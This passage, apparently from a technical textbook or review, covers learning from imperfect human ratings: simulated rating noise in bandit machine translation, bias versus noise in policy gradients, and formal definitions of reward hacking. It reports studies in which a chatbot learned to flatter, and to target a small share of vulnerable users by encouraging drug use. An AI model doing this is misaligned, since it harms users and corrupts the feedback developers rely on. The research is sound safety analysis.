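Parsing contests have nonetheless moved towards scoring content words. Alzetta, Dell'Orletta and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-driven Selection of Difficult-to-Parse Dependency Structures*, explain that the metrics introduced for the 2017 and 2018 shared tasks focus mainly on relations between content words. The aim was to compare languages fairly. Finnish, for instance, often uses a word ending where English uses a preposition, so a score over all words gives an English parser extra links, many of them easy. A score that left out "with"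 would give 3/4 to the parser that attached "friends" wrongly and 4/4 to the one that attached "with" wrongly, ranking them as a reader would want.

There is little evidence, however, that LAS on content words alone is a good stand-in for human judgement. In all five languages of the 2015 study, it correlated less well with the linguists' choices than LAS on all words did. Function words evidently carry some information about which tree is better. A metric that counts them at a reduced weight might do better than one that ignores them, but Plank and colleagues didn't test one.

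Linguists' opinions are also a substitute, because hardly anyone wants a parse for its own sake. The parse feeds another program, which might extract facts from news reports or mark what a negation applies to. Plank and colleagues regard expert judgement as a supplement to testing parsers in such tasks. That testing is difficult because someone has to decide which tasks count. Elming, Johannsen and colleagues (2013) varied the convention for drawing the trees on which they trained parsers, and reported in *Down-stream effects of tree-to-dependency conversions* that the choice had a dramatic effect on results in later tasks. Attachment score measures how well a parser reproduces one convention, so a parser can score highly on trees poorly suited to the program that uses them.

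How much an error matters also changes with the task. A program that records who dined with whom fails if "friends" depends on "pizza", while a program that only looks up the subject of each verb is unaffected by either mistake. If designers know the task, they can score a parse by whether the program that uses it gets the right answer, and train a learner on that score instead of UAS. This score is closer to the objective but coarser, because it gives one right-or-wrong result for the whole tree instead of one for each link.

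## Testing a learner on simulated imperfect ratings

Nobody can measure exactly how far real ratings depart from the objective, because the objective isn't available as a number. In a simulation, the designer chooses both the objective and the distortion, so both are known. Nguyen and colleagues used simulated ratings to test whether a translation system could learn from feedback as imperfect as people's. Their procedure works for any task with an automatic score.

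1. Pick a score that a program can compute for every output, and treat it as the objective.
2. Write a function that distorts this score in the way a rater would.
3. Train the learner on the distorted scores only.
4. Evaluate it on the undistorted score, and compare it with a learner that trained on undistorted scores.

One simulation used sentence-level BLEU with add-one smoothing as the experts' average rating. Simulation also lets developers choose settings before they involve any raters. The organisers of a 2017 WMT task on bandit learning suggested that entrants tune their methods on weak feedback simulated from existing translations, then train on scores from an online service.

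### Three distortions

The first distortion makes ratings coarse. For a score $s$ between 0 and 1 and a whole number $g$,

$$\text{pert}^{\text{gran}}(s; g) = \frac{\text{round}(g s)}{g}.$$

This leaves $g + 1$ levels. With $g = 1$ the rater can only give a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and with $g = 5$ the possible ratings are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Most sentence-level BLEU scores are much closer to 0 than to 1, so the upper levels often go unused.

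The second distortion adds random disagreement. The rating is a draw from a normal distribution whose mean is the true score:

$$\text{pert}^{\text{var}}(s; \lambda) = \mathcal{N}\big(s,\ \lambda\,\sigma(s)^2\big), \qquad \sigma(s) = \begin{cases} 0.64s - 0.02 & \text{if } s < 50 \\ -0.67s + 67 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 to 100. Nguyen and colleagues fitted $\sigma$ to ratings of 7,200 sentences from an earlier study, in which several crowd workers had compared each translation with a reference and rated how well it conveyed the meaning. They took each translation's average rating as its true score and fitted two straight lines to the spread of ratings around it. Raters mostly agreed about very bad and very good translations, but at a mean rating of 50 the standard deviation was about 33 points.

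The parameter $\lambda$ multiplies the variance, so $\lambda = 0.2$ reduces the standard deviation to 45% of the human level, not to 20%. Because a normal distribution is unbounded, a translation worth 50 would get a rating below 0 or above 100 about 14% of the time. Clipping these ratings to the 0–100 scale would slightly raise the average rating of poor translations and slightly lower that of good ones.

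The third distortion is skew:

$$\text{pert}^{\text{skew}}(s; \rho) = s^{\rho}.$$

The rater is harsh when $\rho$ is above 1 and generous when it is below 1. A score of 0.3 becomes 0.0081 at $\rho = 4$ and 0.74 at $\rho = 0.25$.

The table applies the distortions to four translations from the earlier BLEU example, whose reference is "heavy thunderstorm over the capital".

| Output | BLEU | Six levels | Two levels | Harsh, $\rho = 4$ | Generous, $\rho = 0.25$ | Standard deviation at $\lambda = 1$ |
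|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heavy thunderstorm over the desert | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| over the capital heavy thunderstorm | 0.60 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| heavy storm over the capital | 0.53 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| heavy thunderstorm above the capital | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.29 |

With two rating levels, the first three outputs become indistinguishable. Skew keeps all four outputs in order but changes the distances between them. With human-level noise, one rating each for the last two outputs would put them in the right order only about 58% of the time.

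### The translator and its critic

The learner has two networks. The translator is the policy, and the *critic* is the network that supplies the baseline at each word. Both start with supervised data. The translator makes ten passes through a set of reference translations, and the critic makes about five, learning to predict the BLEU scores of translations that the translator samples. The references then disappear. In each bandit round, the translator samples a translation $\hat y$ word by word, and the simulated rater returns one distorted score $R$ for all of it. The algorithm subtracts the critic's prediction from $R$ at each word, so the translator's update is

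$$\sum_{t=1}^{m} \big[R - V(\hat y_{<t}, x)\big]\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\hat y_t \mid \hat y_{<t}, x),$$

where $m$ is the number of words, $\hat y_{<t}$ stands for the words before position $t$, and $V$ is the critic's prediction from those words and the source. The critic learns from the same score by minimising the sum of $[V(\hat y_{<t}, x) - R]^2$ over the same positions.

Suppose the translator samples "heavy storm over the capital" and receives a score of 0.53. If the critic predicted 0.40 before the first word, the difference for "heavy" is +0.13. If the prediction rose to 0.45 after "heavy" and fell to 0.38 after "storm", the difference is +0.08 for "storm" and +0.15 for "over". This sample makes even "storm" more probable, though adding that word lowered the expected score. Over many samples, translations that continue with "thunderstorm" should score higher, and "storm"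 should become less probable.

Nguyen and colleagues had first tried a critic that estimated a separate value for each possible next word, but got no reasonable results. Such a critic tends to overestimate the value of rarely tried words. An earlier translation system had used one successfully, but it had access to reference translations and received a reward after every word. Predicting a single value per position needs fewer parameters and avoids most of that overestimation.

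### Data and measurements

The experiments used transcripts of TED talks, translated from German and Chinese into English. For German, there were 186,000 sentence pairs for supervised training, 167,000 source sentences for learning from scores and 9,100 for testing. The Chinese sets were similar in size. The learner went through the sentences for learning from scores once, in batches of 64. Nguyen and colleagues repeated each experiment five times because both the sampling and the ratings are random.

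Two scores measure improvement. *Per-sentence BLEU* is the average undistorted score of the translations that the learner samples during bandit training. It corresponds to the average expert rating of what users would see while the system learns. *Held-out BLEU* is computed over a whole test set of new sentences, where the translator takes the most probable word at each step instead of sampling.

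The published code, *bandit nmt*, has a thumbs-up-or-down setting and a command for each measure. It needs a 2017 version of the PyTorch library. The German experiments are easier to repeat than the Chinese ones because the instructions list splitting Chinese text into words as unfinished.

### Gains with and without distortion

One pass of training on undistorted scores raised per-sentence BLEU, on a 100-point scale, by 2.82 points for German and 1.08 for Chinese, and five passes raised it by 6.73 and 4.56. The table compares one pass of training on scores with one pass of supervised training on reference translations for the same sentences. Before this comparison, the "weak" models had made one pass through the supervised data instead of ten.

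| Starting model | Measure | Start | Gain from scores | Gain from references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, full | per-sentence | 38.26 | 2.82 | 0.07 |
| German, full | held-out | 24.94 | 1.82 | 1.48 |
| German, weak | per-sentence | 19.15 | 7.07 | 2.94 |
| German, weak | held-out | 19.63 | 1.61 | 3.94 |
| Chinese, full | per-sentence | 32.79 | 1.08 | 0.36 |
| Chinese, full | held-out | 13.73 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
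| Chinese, weak | per-sentence | 14.77 | 3.60 | 1.11 |
| Chinese, weak | held-out | 9.34 | 0.92 | 2.31 |

Nguyen and colleagues then applied the distortions one at a time to the fully pre-trained models.

Coarse ratings did little harm. With six or more levels, the gain in per-sentence BLEU was as large as with continuous scores. The gain shrank steadily with fewer levels, but the reported gain was still at least one point with only two. For Chinese, that would be nearly all of the 1.08-point gain from undistorted scores.

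Variance reduced the gain the most. The learner tolerated about 20% of the human variance without loss. At the full human level, the gain fell by about 30% for both languages, to roughly 2.0 points for German and 0.75 for Chinese. Beyond that level it fell quickly, but the models still improved overall. They learned even though, under the formula, ratings of a German translation with the average score of 38 have a standard deviation of about 24 points, more than eight times the total undistorted gain.

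Under most skews, the learner kept at least 90% of its gain. Generous ratings did not affect the gain for Chinese and reduced it by 7% for German. Only the harshest raters ($\rho = 4$) caused a serious loss, up to 35% for Chinese. Held-out BLEU followed broadly the same patterns.

In their introduction, Nguyen and colleagues write that realistic noise does not significantly degrade the results. That is fair for coarse ratings and moderate skew, but at the variance measured in real raters, the learner lost 30% of its gain, which is substantial. They also didn't test these faults in combination, though a star rating from a harsh and inconsistent reader is coarse, skewed and variable at once.

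### Why the two measures disagree

For the weak German model, training on scores did far better than supervised training on per-sentence BLEU (7.07 points against 2.94) but far worse on held-out BLEU (1.61 against 3.94). Neither result involved any distortion, and both measures are forms of BLEU.

The measures differ in the sentences they cover, in whether BLEU is computed per sentence or over the whole set, and in how the system produces its translations. The last difference alone can create a gain. Suppose the policy gives 60% probability to a translation that scores 0.5 and 40% to others that score 0.2 on average. Its samples average 0.38. If training raises the 60% to 90%, they average 0.47, a gain of 9 points on the 100-point scale. The most probable translation stays the same, so a user who always receives that translation would notice no change.

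Supervised training doesn't directly reward this kind of concentration, which may be why it looks so poor on the per-sentence measure. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the fully trained models gained so little on it from supervised training because they had reached their full capacity. But the same supervised pass raised held-out BLEU by 1.48 and 1.18 points, so the models could evidently still learn. Scoring the most probable translations of the bandit sentences alongside the sampled ones would show how much of the gain comes from concentration.

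Part of a gain on held-out data may also come from the model concentrating probability on words it already ranks highest. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German-English system with BLEU as the reward, and its test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every translation a reward of 1, which contains no information about quality, the score rose to 30.72. The updates from a constant reward cancel on average, but in their simulations a single update was much more likely to raise the probability of the most probable words than to lower it. They concluded that some reported gains may come from this concentration and have little to do with the reward.

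Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the test under more conditions and disagreed in part. When they adapted a system trained on other data to TED talks, informative rewards raised BLEU from 20.35 by up to 4.5 points with one sample per sentence. A constant reward raised it by only 0.09 points, even after they lowered the learning rate to keep it from doing harm, so the information in the reward mattered in this setting. When they started with a system already trained on TED talks, even informative rewards added only about half a point. They concluded that gains vanish when feedback comes on data the model has already learned from.

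Nguyen and colleagues' learner is less exposed to this problem because its critic soon learns to predict a constant reward, which shrinks the updates towards zero. But their experiments resemble the less favourable of Kiegeland and Kreutzer's two conditions, since over 95% of the bandit sentences had already appeared in supervised training. A control run with a constant or shuffled score would take little extra work and would show how much of an improvement depends on the ratings.

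### What the simulated raters leave out

All three distortions depend only on the BLEU score, so two translations with the same score have the same chance of each rating, whatever words they contain. A higher BLEU score never lowers the average rating, so for any sentence, the translation with the highest BLEU score has the highest average rating or ties for it. A learner can fail to improve on such ratings, but they give it hardly any incentive to produce worse translations. The experiment could not have produced a system whose ratings keep rising while its translations get worse.

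No rater in the simulation likes a feature unrelated to quality, such as length, politeness or confident wording. That is a different fault from those on the authors' list, and a simple addition to the procedure would cover it:

$$s' = s + \mu f(\hat y),$$

where $f(\hat y)$ measures the irrelevant feature and $\mu$ sets the strength of the bias. If $f$ is 1 for translations that end in an exclamation mark and $\mu$ is 0.1, a translation worth 0.53 with the mark gets a higher rating than one worth 0.60 without it. *ABC-Align* (2026) uses a synthetic teacher of this kind, whose reward is the true reward plus an adjustable amount of a random extra direction.

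Nguyen and colleagues also leave the first of their four objections, imperfect correlation, largely untested. They point out that their translator was pre-trained to make the reference translations probable and then had to raise BLEU, which is a real mismatch. But the final evaluation still uses BLEU in place of the experts' judgement, so a system that learned to write "desert" for "capital" because the error lowers BLEU only slightly would be rated nearly as good as before.

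The simulated noise depends on the score but not on the sentence. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect real noise to vary with the input. Raters probably agree more about a weather report than about a joke. *CleanRM* (2026) makes the same point about feedback on language models, where judgements are consistent only when the instructions are clear. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that errors can be concentrated in certain kinds of prompt and shared by raters who work under the same conditions. In that case, adding raters from the same pool would not cancel the errors.

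The simulated raters are also too uniform. Nguyen and colleagues describe non-experts as typically either harsh or generous, but their formula gives every rater in a run the same $\rho$. If half the raters had $\rho = 4$ and half had $\rho = 0.25$, a translation worth 0.3 would receive 0.01 or 0.74 depending on who rated it. Skew would then also produce variance, the fault the learner handled worst. The variance formula is meant to describe experts, but it comes from crowd workers who could see a reference translation. Experts might agree with each other more than these workers did, and ordinary users without a reference might agree less.

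Before the bandit phase, the critic learned from undistorted BLEU scores on a set that contained nearly all the bandit sentences. It could therefore already predict each sentence's score fairly well when that phase began, which probably helped the learner withstand noisy ratings. A developer who has only real ratings would lack this advantage and would have to train the critic on those ratings.

### Errors that repeat

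Later simulations, mostly with language models, have addressed some of these omissions. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, applied the same basic design to programming. Their objective was the share of unit tests (small automatic checks) that a program passes. They reversed test results at random during training, then evaluated the model with the correct tests.

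The Qwen3 8B model scored 0.890 after training without noise. When all the results for a problem were reversed together, the score stayed within one percentage point of that at noise rates up to 20% and fell by about two points at 30%. From 40%, it dropped substantially. The 95% interval at a rate of 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a larger loss is possible at that rate.

Errors at the same rate did different amounts of damage depending on their pattern. The model's best score without errors was 0.900. At a 10% error rate, it reached 0.891 when whole problems were affected together and 0.854 when each test result could be wrong separately, though the second figure comes from only two runs. When a language model judged whether programs would pass, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, in one run each.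 A simulation that matches only the error rate of real raters can therefore be misleading.

Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so no error persisted. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) instead put a fixed wrong answer to a mathematics problem in the key, so the learner was rewarded for that answer every time. A model trained entirely on such answers was 9% less accurate on a standard test than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. When 10% of the answers were wrong, the model was 1.5% less accurate.

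The wrong answers came from the same model that Zhu and Kang then trained, so the key rewarded mistakes the model was already inclined to make. The model's average reward was 149% higher than with the correct key. Raters who share a system's misconceptions could have a similar effect.

Earlier researchers had reported that a model trained only on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked the data and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program hadn't recognised a correct answer written in a different form. Anyone who simulates bad ratings should inspect a sample to confirm that they are bad in the intended way.

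### Raters with a bias

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, simulated raters who favour something unrelated to quality. They took pairs of chatbot answers and ended each answer with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race. Four of sixty simulated raters judged each pair, and their choices depended on quality and on a personal bias towards certain names. Given two equally good answers, a rater with the average bias would pick the one with the favoured kind of name about 73% of the time.

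They then trained a language model on these choices with Direct Preference Optimization, a standard method that makes preferred answers more probable without a separate reward model. The model initially signed with both kinds of name equally often, but after training it gave the favoured kind a probability of 0.96.

Ferrara and colleagues' own method adds a parameter for each annotator's bias. It removed 81 to 95% of the shift, but the designer has to name the suspect feature in advance. They also prove that the choices show only how the annotators' biases differ. If all annotators favour a name equally, their choices look the same as if that name really made an answer better. In the simulation, the researchers knew which was true because they had planted the bias.

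Biased scores can also leave a system worse than when it started, which none of the distortions in the 2017 study did. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a model trained on raw scores from a critic that favoured short answers shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps. Its validation score fell by 17 points in that time and by 32 points after 230 steps.

The worst kind of distortion also depends on what the ratings are for. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) tested a learner that predicted people's ratings from the scores of several automatic judges. The simulated raters were consistently harsh or lenient, randomly inconsistent, or inclined to use only part of the scale. Random noise did less harm than the other distortions, whereas variance harmed Nguyen and colleagues' translator more than skew did. The predictor had to reproduce the ratings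 themselves, while the translator only had to learn which translations were better.

Bias can also be confined to a few users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used language models to simulate users who gave a chatbot a thumbs up or down. In conversations resembling therapy, some of these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged them, while behaving properly with everyone else. In the 2017 simulation, an unusual 2% of raters would only have added some noise, because the source sentences didn't indicate who would rate the translations.

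Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated feedback is not representative of real users in every setting, and argue only that some minority of people plausibly behaves this way. Using language models as raters also introduces differences from real users that a formula like $s^\rho$ does not. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones and found that both preferred longer answers to a similar degree. But the chatbots gave more sycophantic and more opinionated answers to simulated users than to people, partly because the simulated users wrote differently. A learner tested on such simulated users is therefore rated on different answers from those it would give to real people.

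## Working out how an error in the score changes what is learned

The simulations seem to conflict on which fault in a score does the most harm. Random disagreement between raters harmed the 2017 translator more than harshness or leniency did, yet a critic that consistently scored short answers higher ruined a language model within 230 steps. The policy gradient formula explains the difference. An error that scatters ratings around an output's average slows learning, while an error in the average itself can change what the system learns.

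### Noise around the average

Suppose that many raters scored the same output for the same input, and call their average $\bar R(\hat y, x)$. A single received score then splits into three parts:

$$R = R^* + \delta + \varepsilon.$$

$R^*$ is the objective. The systematic error $\delta = \bar R - R^*$ is the amount by which the output's average score misses the objective, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is the difference between one rating and that average. The gradient splits in the same way:

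$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R^* - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta\big].$$

The last term is zero. For a given input and output, $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta$ does not depend on the rating, and the noise that multiplies it averages to zero. So on average, noisy ratings change the system in the same direction as noiseless ones. This requires the noise to average to zero for each output separately. If raters overrate long answers and underrate short ones, those errors belong to $\delta$, even if they cancel over the whole dataset.

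Noise increases the number of ratings a learner needs. Suppose the true scores of a system's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.15, and each rating adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.30. Variances add, so the ratings have a variance of $0.15^2 + 0.30^2 = 0.1125$, five times the 0.0225 they would have without noise. Averaging over $n$ ratings divides the variance by $n$, so the learner needs about five times as many ratings for an equally precise update. This assumes that the baseline removes the average score and that the size of $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta$ is unrelated to the score. Nguyen and colleagues' translator went through its data once, so it had no extra ratings to average out the noise, which probably explains why it lost 30% of its gain.

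If ratings are the main expense, it is better to rate new outputs than to rate the same ones again. Four ratings per output would reduce the noise variance from 0.09 to 0.0225 and the total variance to 0.045, twice the noiseless figure. The learner would then need twice as many outputs as in the noiseless case, each rated four times. That is eight times as many ratings, compared with five times as many when each output is rated once. A designer still needs some repeated ratings to measure the noise.

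Heidelberg University's *RL in NMT*, a critical review of reinforcement learning in neural machine translation, discusses two other ways to steady the updates, which are using a good baseline and sampling several translations per sentence. Sampling several translations works in simulations, where a program can score any number of them against a reference, but bandit feedback provides a score for only one.

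Noise also affects some algorithms in a way the formula leaves out. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, samples several outputs per input, subtracts the group's average from each score and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example, noise raises that standard deviation from 0.15 to about 0.34, so a given difference in quality counts only 45% as much as it would without noise.

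### Errors in the average

More ratings don't remove the systematic error $\delta$, but it only does harm when it differs between outputs for the same input. If $\delta$ is the same for all outputs of an input, its term in the gradient is zero, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the average update. For example, a rater who deducts 0.2 from every translation of a difficult sentence doesn't change the direction of the average update.

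Suppose a chat assistant can answer a question plainly, with quality 0.7, or with flattery, with quality 0.5. If flattery adds 0.3 to the average rating, the flattering answer averages 0.8 and the plain one 0.7. If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 0.30, the flattering answer scores higher 59% of the time when each answer is rated once. When each is rated a hundred times, the flattering answer has the higher average 99% of the time.

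An assistant that starts by giving each answer half the time has an average quality of 0.60 and an average rating of 0.75. Training moves it towards flattery until the rating reaches 0.80 and the quality falls to 0.50. The ratings contain only the sum $R^* + \delta$, so separating the two terms requires outside information, such as judgements from people whom flattery doesn't sway.

### Harsh and lenient scales

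Skew also changes the average score, but it usually does less damage. If the average rating always rises with quality, as it did on the harsh and generous scales in the 2017 simulation, a system that can choose freely for each input still has the same best outputs.

Real systems use the same parameters for every input, so they may have to do worse on one input to do better on another. Suppose a translator can use one of two styles for all sentences, and a lenient rater reports the square root of each translation's quality.

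| Style | Quality, sentence 1 | Quality, sentence 2 | Average quality | Average lenient rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.550 − 0.050 = 0.500 | 0.707 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.698 |

Style A's average quality is 0.05 below style B's, but the lenient rater scores it higher, so training would settle on the worse style. Leniency favours even quality because it shrinks differences at the top of the scale more than at the bottom. Harshness favours uneven quality because it shrinks differences at the bottom more. If style A had a quality of 0.6 on both sentences, it would be better than style B, but a harsh rater who squared the quality would give it an average score of 0.36 and style B 0.425.

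The same arithmetic applies when readers disagree about a single sentence, with the two columns standing for two groups of readers instead of two sentences. A translation that everyone finds middling can get a higher average from lenient raters than one that half of them love, even if the system can choose freely for each input. The final average needs to rise with quality, and a skewed scale applied to each reader's opinion doesn't guarantee that.

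Skew also changes the size of the updates. Two translations worth 0.3 and 0.4 differ by 0.1 on an unskewed scale, by 0.055 on the most generous scale in the 2017 simulation, and by less than 0.018 on the harshest. Most of the translator's outputs in that simulation had low BLEU scores, so harsh ratings made the differences between them tiny. This probably explains why the harshest ratings reduced the translator's gain by up to a third, even though they didn't change the order of any two translations.

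Noise can partly repair coarse ratings. Suppose a rater gives a thumbs up whenever a translation's quality seems higher than 0.5. A perfectly consistent rater would approve translations of quality 0.55 and 0.75 every time, so the learner couldn't tell them apart. If the rater's impressions vary with a standard deviation of 0.30, the translations get a thumbs up 57% and 80% of the time. The average rating then rises with quality, though the learner needs many ratings to detect the difference.

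### When a stand-in reward can never mislead

Designers would like a condition under which a score is safe to train on, however far training goes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for one. They call two reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

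where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected values of the two rewards. If no such pair exists, an improvement by one reward can never be a deterioration by the other.

They proved that this almost never holds when the set contains all policies, including those that choose at random. The exceptions are a constant reward and two rewards that put all policies in the same order. This is because expected reward is linear in the probabilities. A policy that always produces an output worth 0.5 is worse than one that tosses a coin between outputs worth 0.9 and 0.2, but a lenient rater who scores each output at the square root of its worth reverses the comparison, as happened with the two styles. For a single input, only adding a constant to the objective or multiplying it by a positive number preserves every such comparison. Restricting the set to policies that already score well on the stand-in doesn't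 help.

With a finite set of policies, safe pairs that are neither constant nor equivalent always exist, but small changes can make them unsafe. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses which rooms to clean among an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is worth 1 and the robot gets credit only for the attic and bedroom, no choice of rooms can score higher than another while being worth less. If it gets credit only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though it is worth half as much. Equal credit for all rooms is safe when they are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone, though it is worth only 2.5.

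Almost any user score fails this test, so failing it is only weak evidence that a particular training run will go wrong. Under the definition, a score fails if any misleading pair of policies exists, even if training would never move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is conservative. They suggest treating learned rewards as aids to training a policy rather than as specifications to optimise.

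*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) observes that stand-in rewards for complex tasks are nearly always wrong somewhere, and proposes a definition of hackability that is closer to practice. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the stand-in must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the system before training. The stand-in is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy.

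By this definition the starting system matters as much as the score. The table adds a third, poor answer to the flattery example.

| Answer | Quality | Average rating | Probability, weak start | Probability, strong start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| poor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.1 |
| flattering | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| plain | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1/3 | 0.7 |

Training until the rating is as high as possible produces the flattering answer every time, with a quality of 0.50. That is better than the weak system's average of 0.43 but worse than the strong system's 0.60. Before training, the ratings correlate well with quality for both systems (0.89 for the weak one and 0.80 for the strong one), so the designer could not have concluded from a high correlation that training was safe.

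### Errors that hardly matter and errors that help

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study how a wrong score affects the speed of training as well as its end point. They classify errors as harmful, benign or beneficial according to how each affects the rise in the true reward.

Their analysis uses a softmax policy. Each output has a number called a logit, and the policy turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. In the simplest case, where a change to one output's logit doesn't affect the others, training on exact gradients changes the logit $z_y$ of output $y$ at the rate

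$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = P(y)\,\big[R(y) - J\big].$$

An output's probability rises if its score $R(y)$ exceeds the current average score $J$, and the change is proportional to that probability. Most of the classification follows from these two factors.

Many errors on low-scored outputs are harmless because training compares each score with the average. Suppose the average is 0.4 and a translation worth 0.1 gets 0.3. Its logit still falls, and since the average never goes down during training in this setting, the translation stays below it. The exception is a good output that raters have scored below the average, especially the best one, because training then suppresses what the designers want.

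The factor $P(y)$ makes errors on improbable outputs harmless, at least for a while. Shang and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ only on a set of outputs with a very small starting probability, training on either leads to nearly the same policy up to a time $T$. The permitted probability shrinks exponentially with $T$. If the outputs' feature vectors have length 1, the largest error is 1 and the policies may differ by at most 0.01, the permitted probability is about one in a million for $T = 1$ and four in a hundred billion for $T = 2$. The theorem therefore guarantees little about long training, where an overrated output that was rare at first can eventually dominate.

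Beneficial errors come from the same factor. A decent, common output can gain probability faster than an excellent, rare one. In the table, rewards run from −1 to 1, and the last two columns show how fast each logit changes at the start.

| Output | True reward | Starting probability | Change with true rewards | Change if the mediocre output gets −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best | 1 | 0.01 | +0.003 | +0.020 |
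| mediocre | 0.8 | 0.92 | +0.114 | −0.018 |
| bad | −1 | 0.07 | −0.117 | −0.001 |

With true rewards, the mediocre output's logit grows about 35 times as fast as the best one's, and the best output loses probability. Once the policy produces the mediocre output nearly every time, the reward hardly varies, so there is little to learn from and training stalls. If a rater wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, only the best output has an above-average reward, so its probability rises from the start. In simulations with these three rewards, Shang and colleagues found that the policy lingered on the mediocre output when the rewards were true and went straight to the best one when the rater made this error.

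Their main theorem is that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts with a small enough probability $p$. Training on the true reward takes time of at least order $p^{-14/13}$, while training on a reward that underrates the mediocre output takes at most order $p^{-1}$. As $p$ shrinks, the difference between the two times grows without limit, but their guaranteed ratio grows only as $p^{-1/13}$, so $p$ has to shrink by a factor of ten trillion for the ratio to grow tenfold. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the theorem also requires $p$ to be below roughly one in a million. A particular long sentence often has a lower probability than that, so this condition is less restrictive than it sounds.

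The classification includes two kinds of harmful error. If a bad output scores higher than the best one, training to the end produces the bad output, as with flattery. If a bad output gets a middling score, training still reaches the best output eventually, but the bad one can delay it for a long time. A fluent mistranslation that readers give three stars could cause such a delay, provided the system already produces it often.

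Underrating a mediocre output does not always help, because outputs share parameters. When an update that favours the mediocre output also favours the best one, the mediocre output may not delay training. If the two are extremely similar, the system may need to be rewarded for the mediocre output to reach the best one. "Heavy storm over the capital" and "heavy thunderstorm over the capital" differ by one word, so penalising the first would probably make the second less likely too. When updates that favour one output make the other less likely, the delay is longer than in the simple case and can be permanent.

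Shang and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of their theory. It covers a single input, a linear softmax policy and exact gradients, whereas a real system has many inputs, a neural network and noisy gradient estimates from samples. They found similar stalling in simulations with sampled gradients, but how errors on one input affect learning on another remains an open question.

### Tests on reward models and partial credit

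The theory matters in practice for reward models, which predict the score a person would give. Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the answer people preferred above the others. Every wrong ranking lowers this measure by the same amount.

Shang and colleagues' *harm-aware* accuracy does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected answer scores below the average answer from the system about to be trained. Suppose a reward model gives the preferred answer 0.3 and the rejected one 0.4. If the system's answers average 0.5, training is unlikely to make either answer more probable, so the wrong ranking is not counted. If they average 0.35, training would make the rejected answer more probable, so the wrong ranking counts as an error.

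The idea was tested by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. The harm-aware measure was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward models would lead to the largest improvement. The theory also suggests giving less weight to improbable answers, but this did not help consistently. All the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative, so neither measure is a safe way to choose a reward model.

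The true reward in these tests was another reward model, which the researchers had kept out of training. Results were similar when a GPT model compared the answers, but no people judged them. Accuracy on a standard benchmark predicted the outcome much less well than accuracy on examples from the training set, so designers should check a reward model, like a metric, on the kind of outputs it will score.

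The researchers also tested whether partly correct answers should earn partial credit. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, prompts with two extra requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each requirement met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model found one requirement much easier at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

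There were exceptions, including cases where the system learned both requirements from partial credit and neither from the all-or-nothing reward. A system that almost never produces a fully correct answer gets almost no information from an all-or-nothing reward. Shang and colleagues cite a study in which starting with partial credit and switching later worked better. This means that a system could sometimes learn more from a thumbs up or down than from a five-star rating, if users withhold the thumbs up from mediocre outputs and the system already produces some excellent ones. Nobody seems to have tested this with real users.

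### Gains that don't depend on the score

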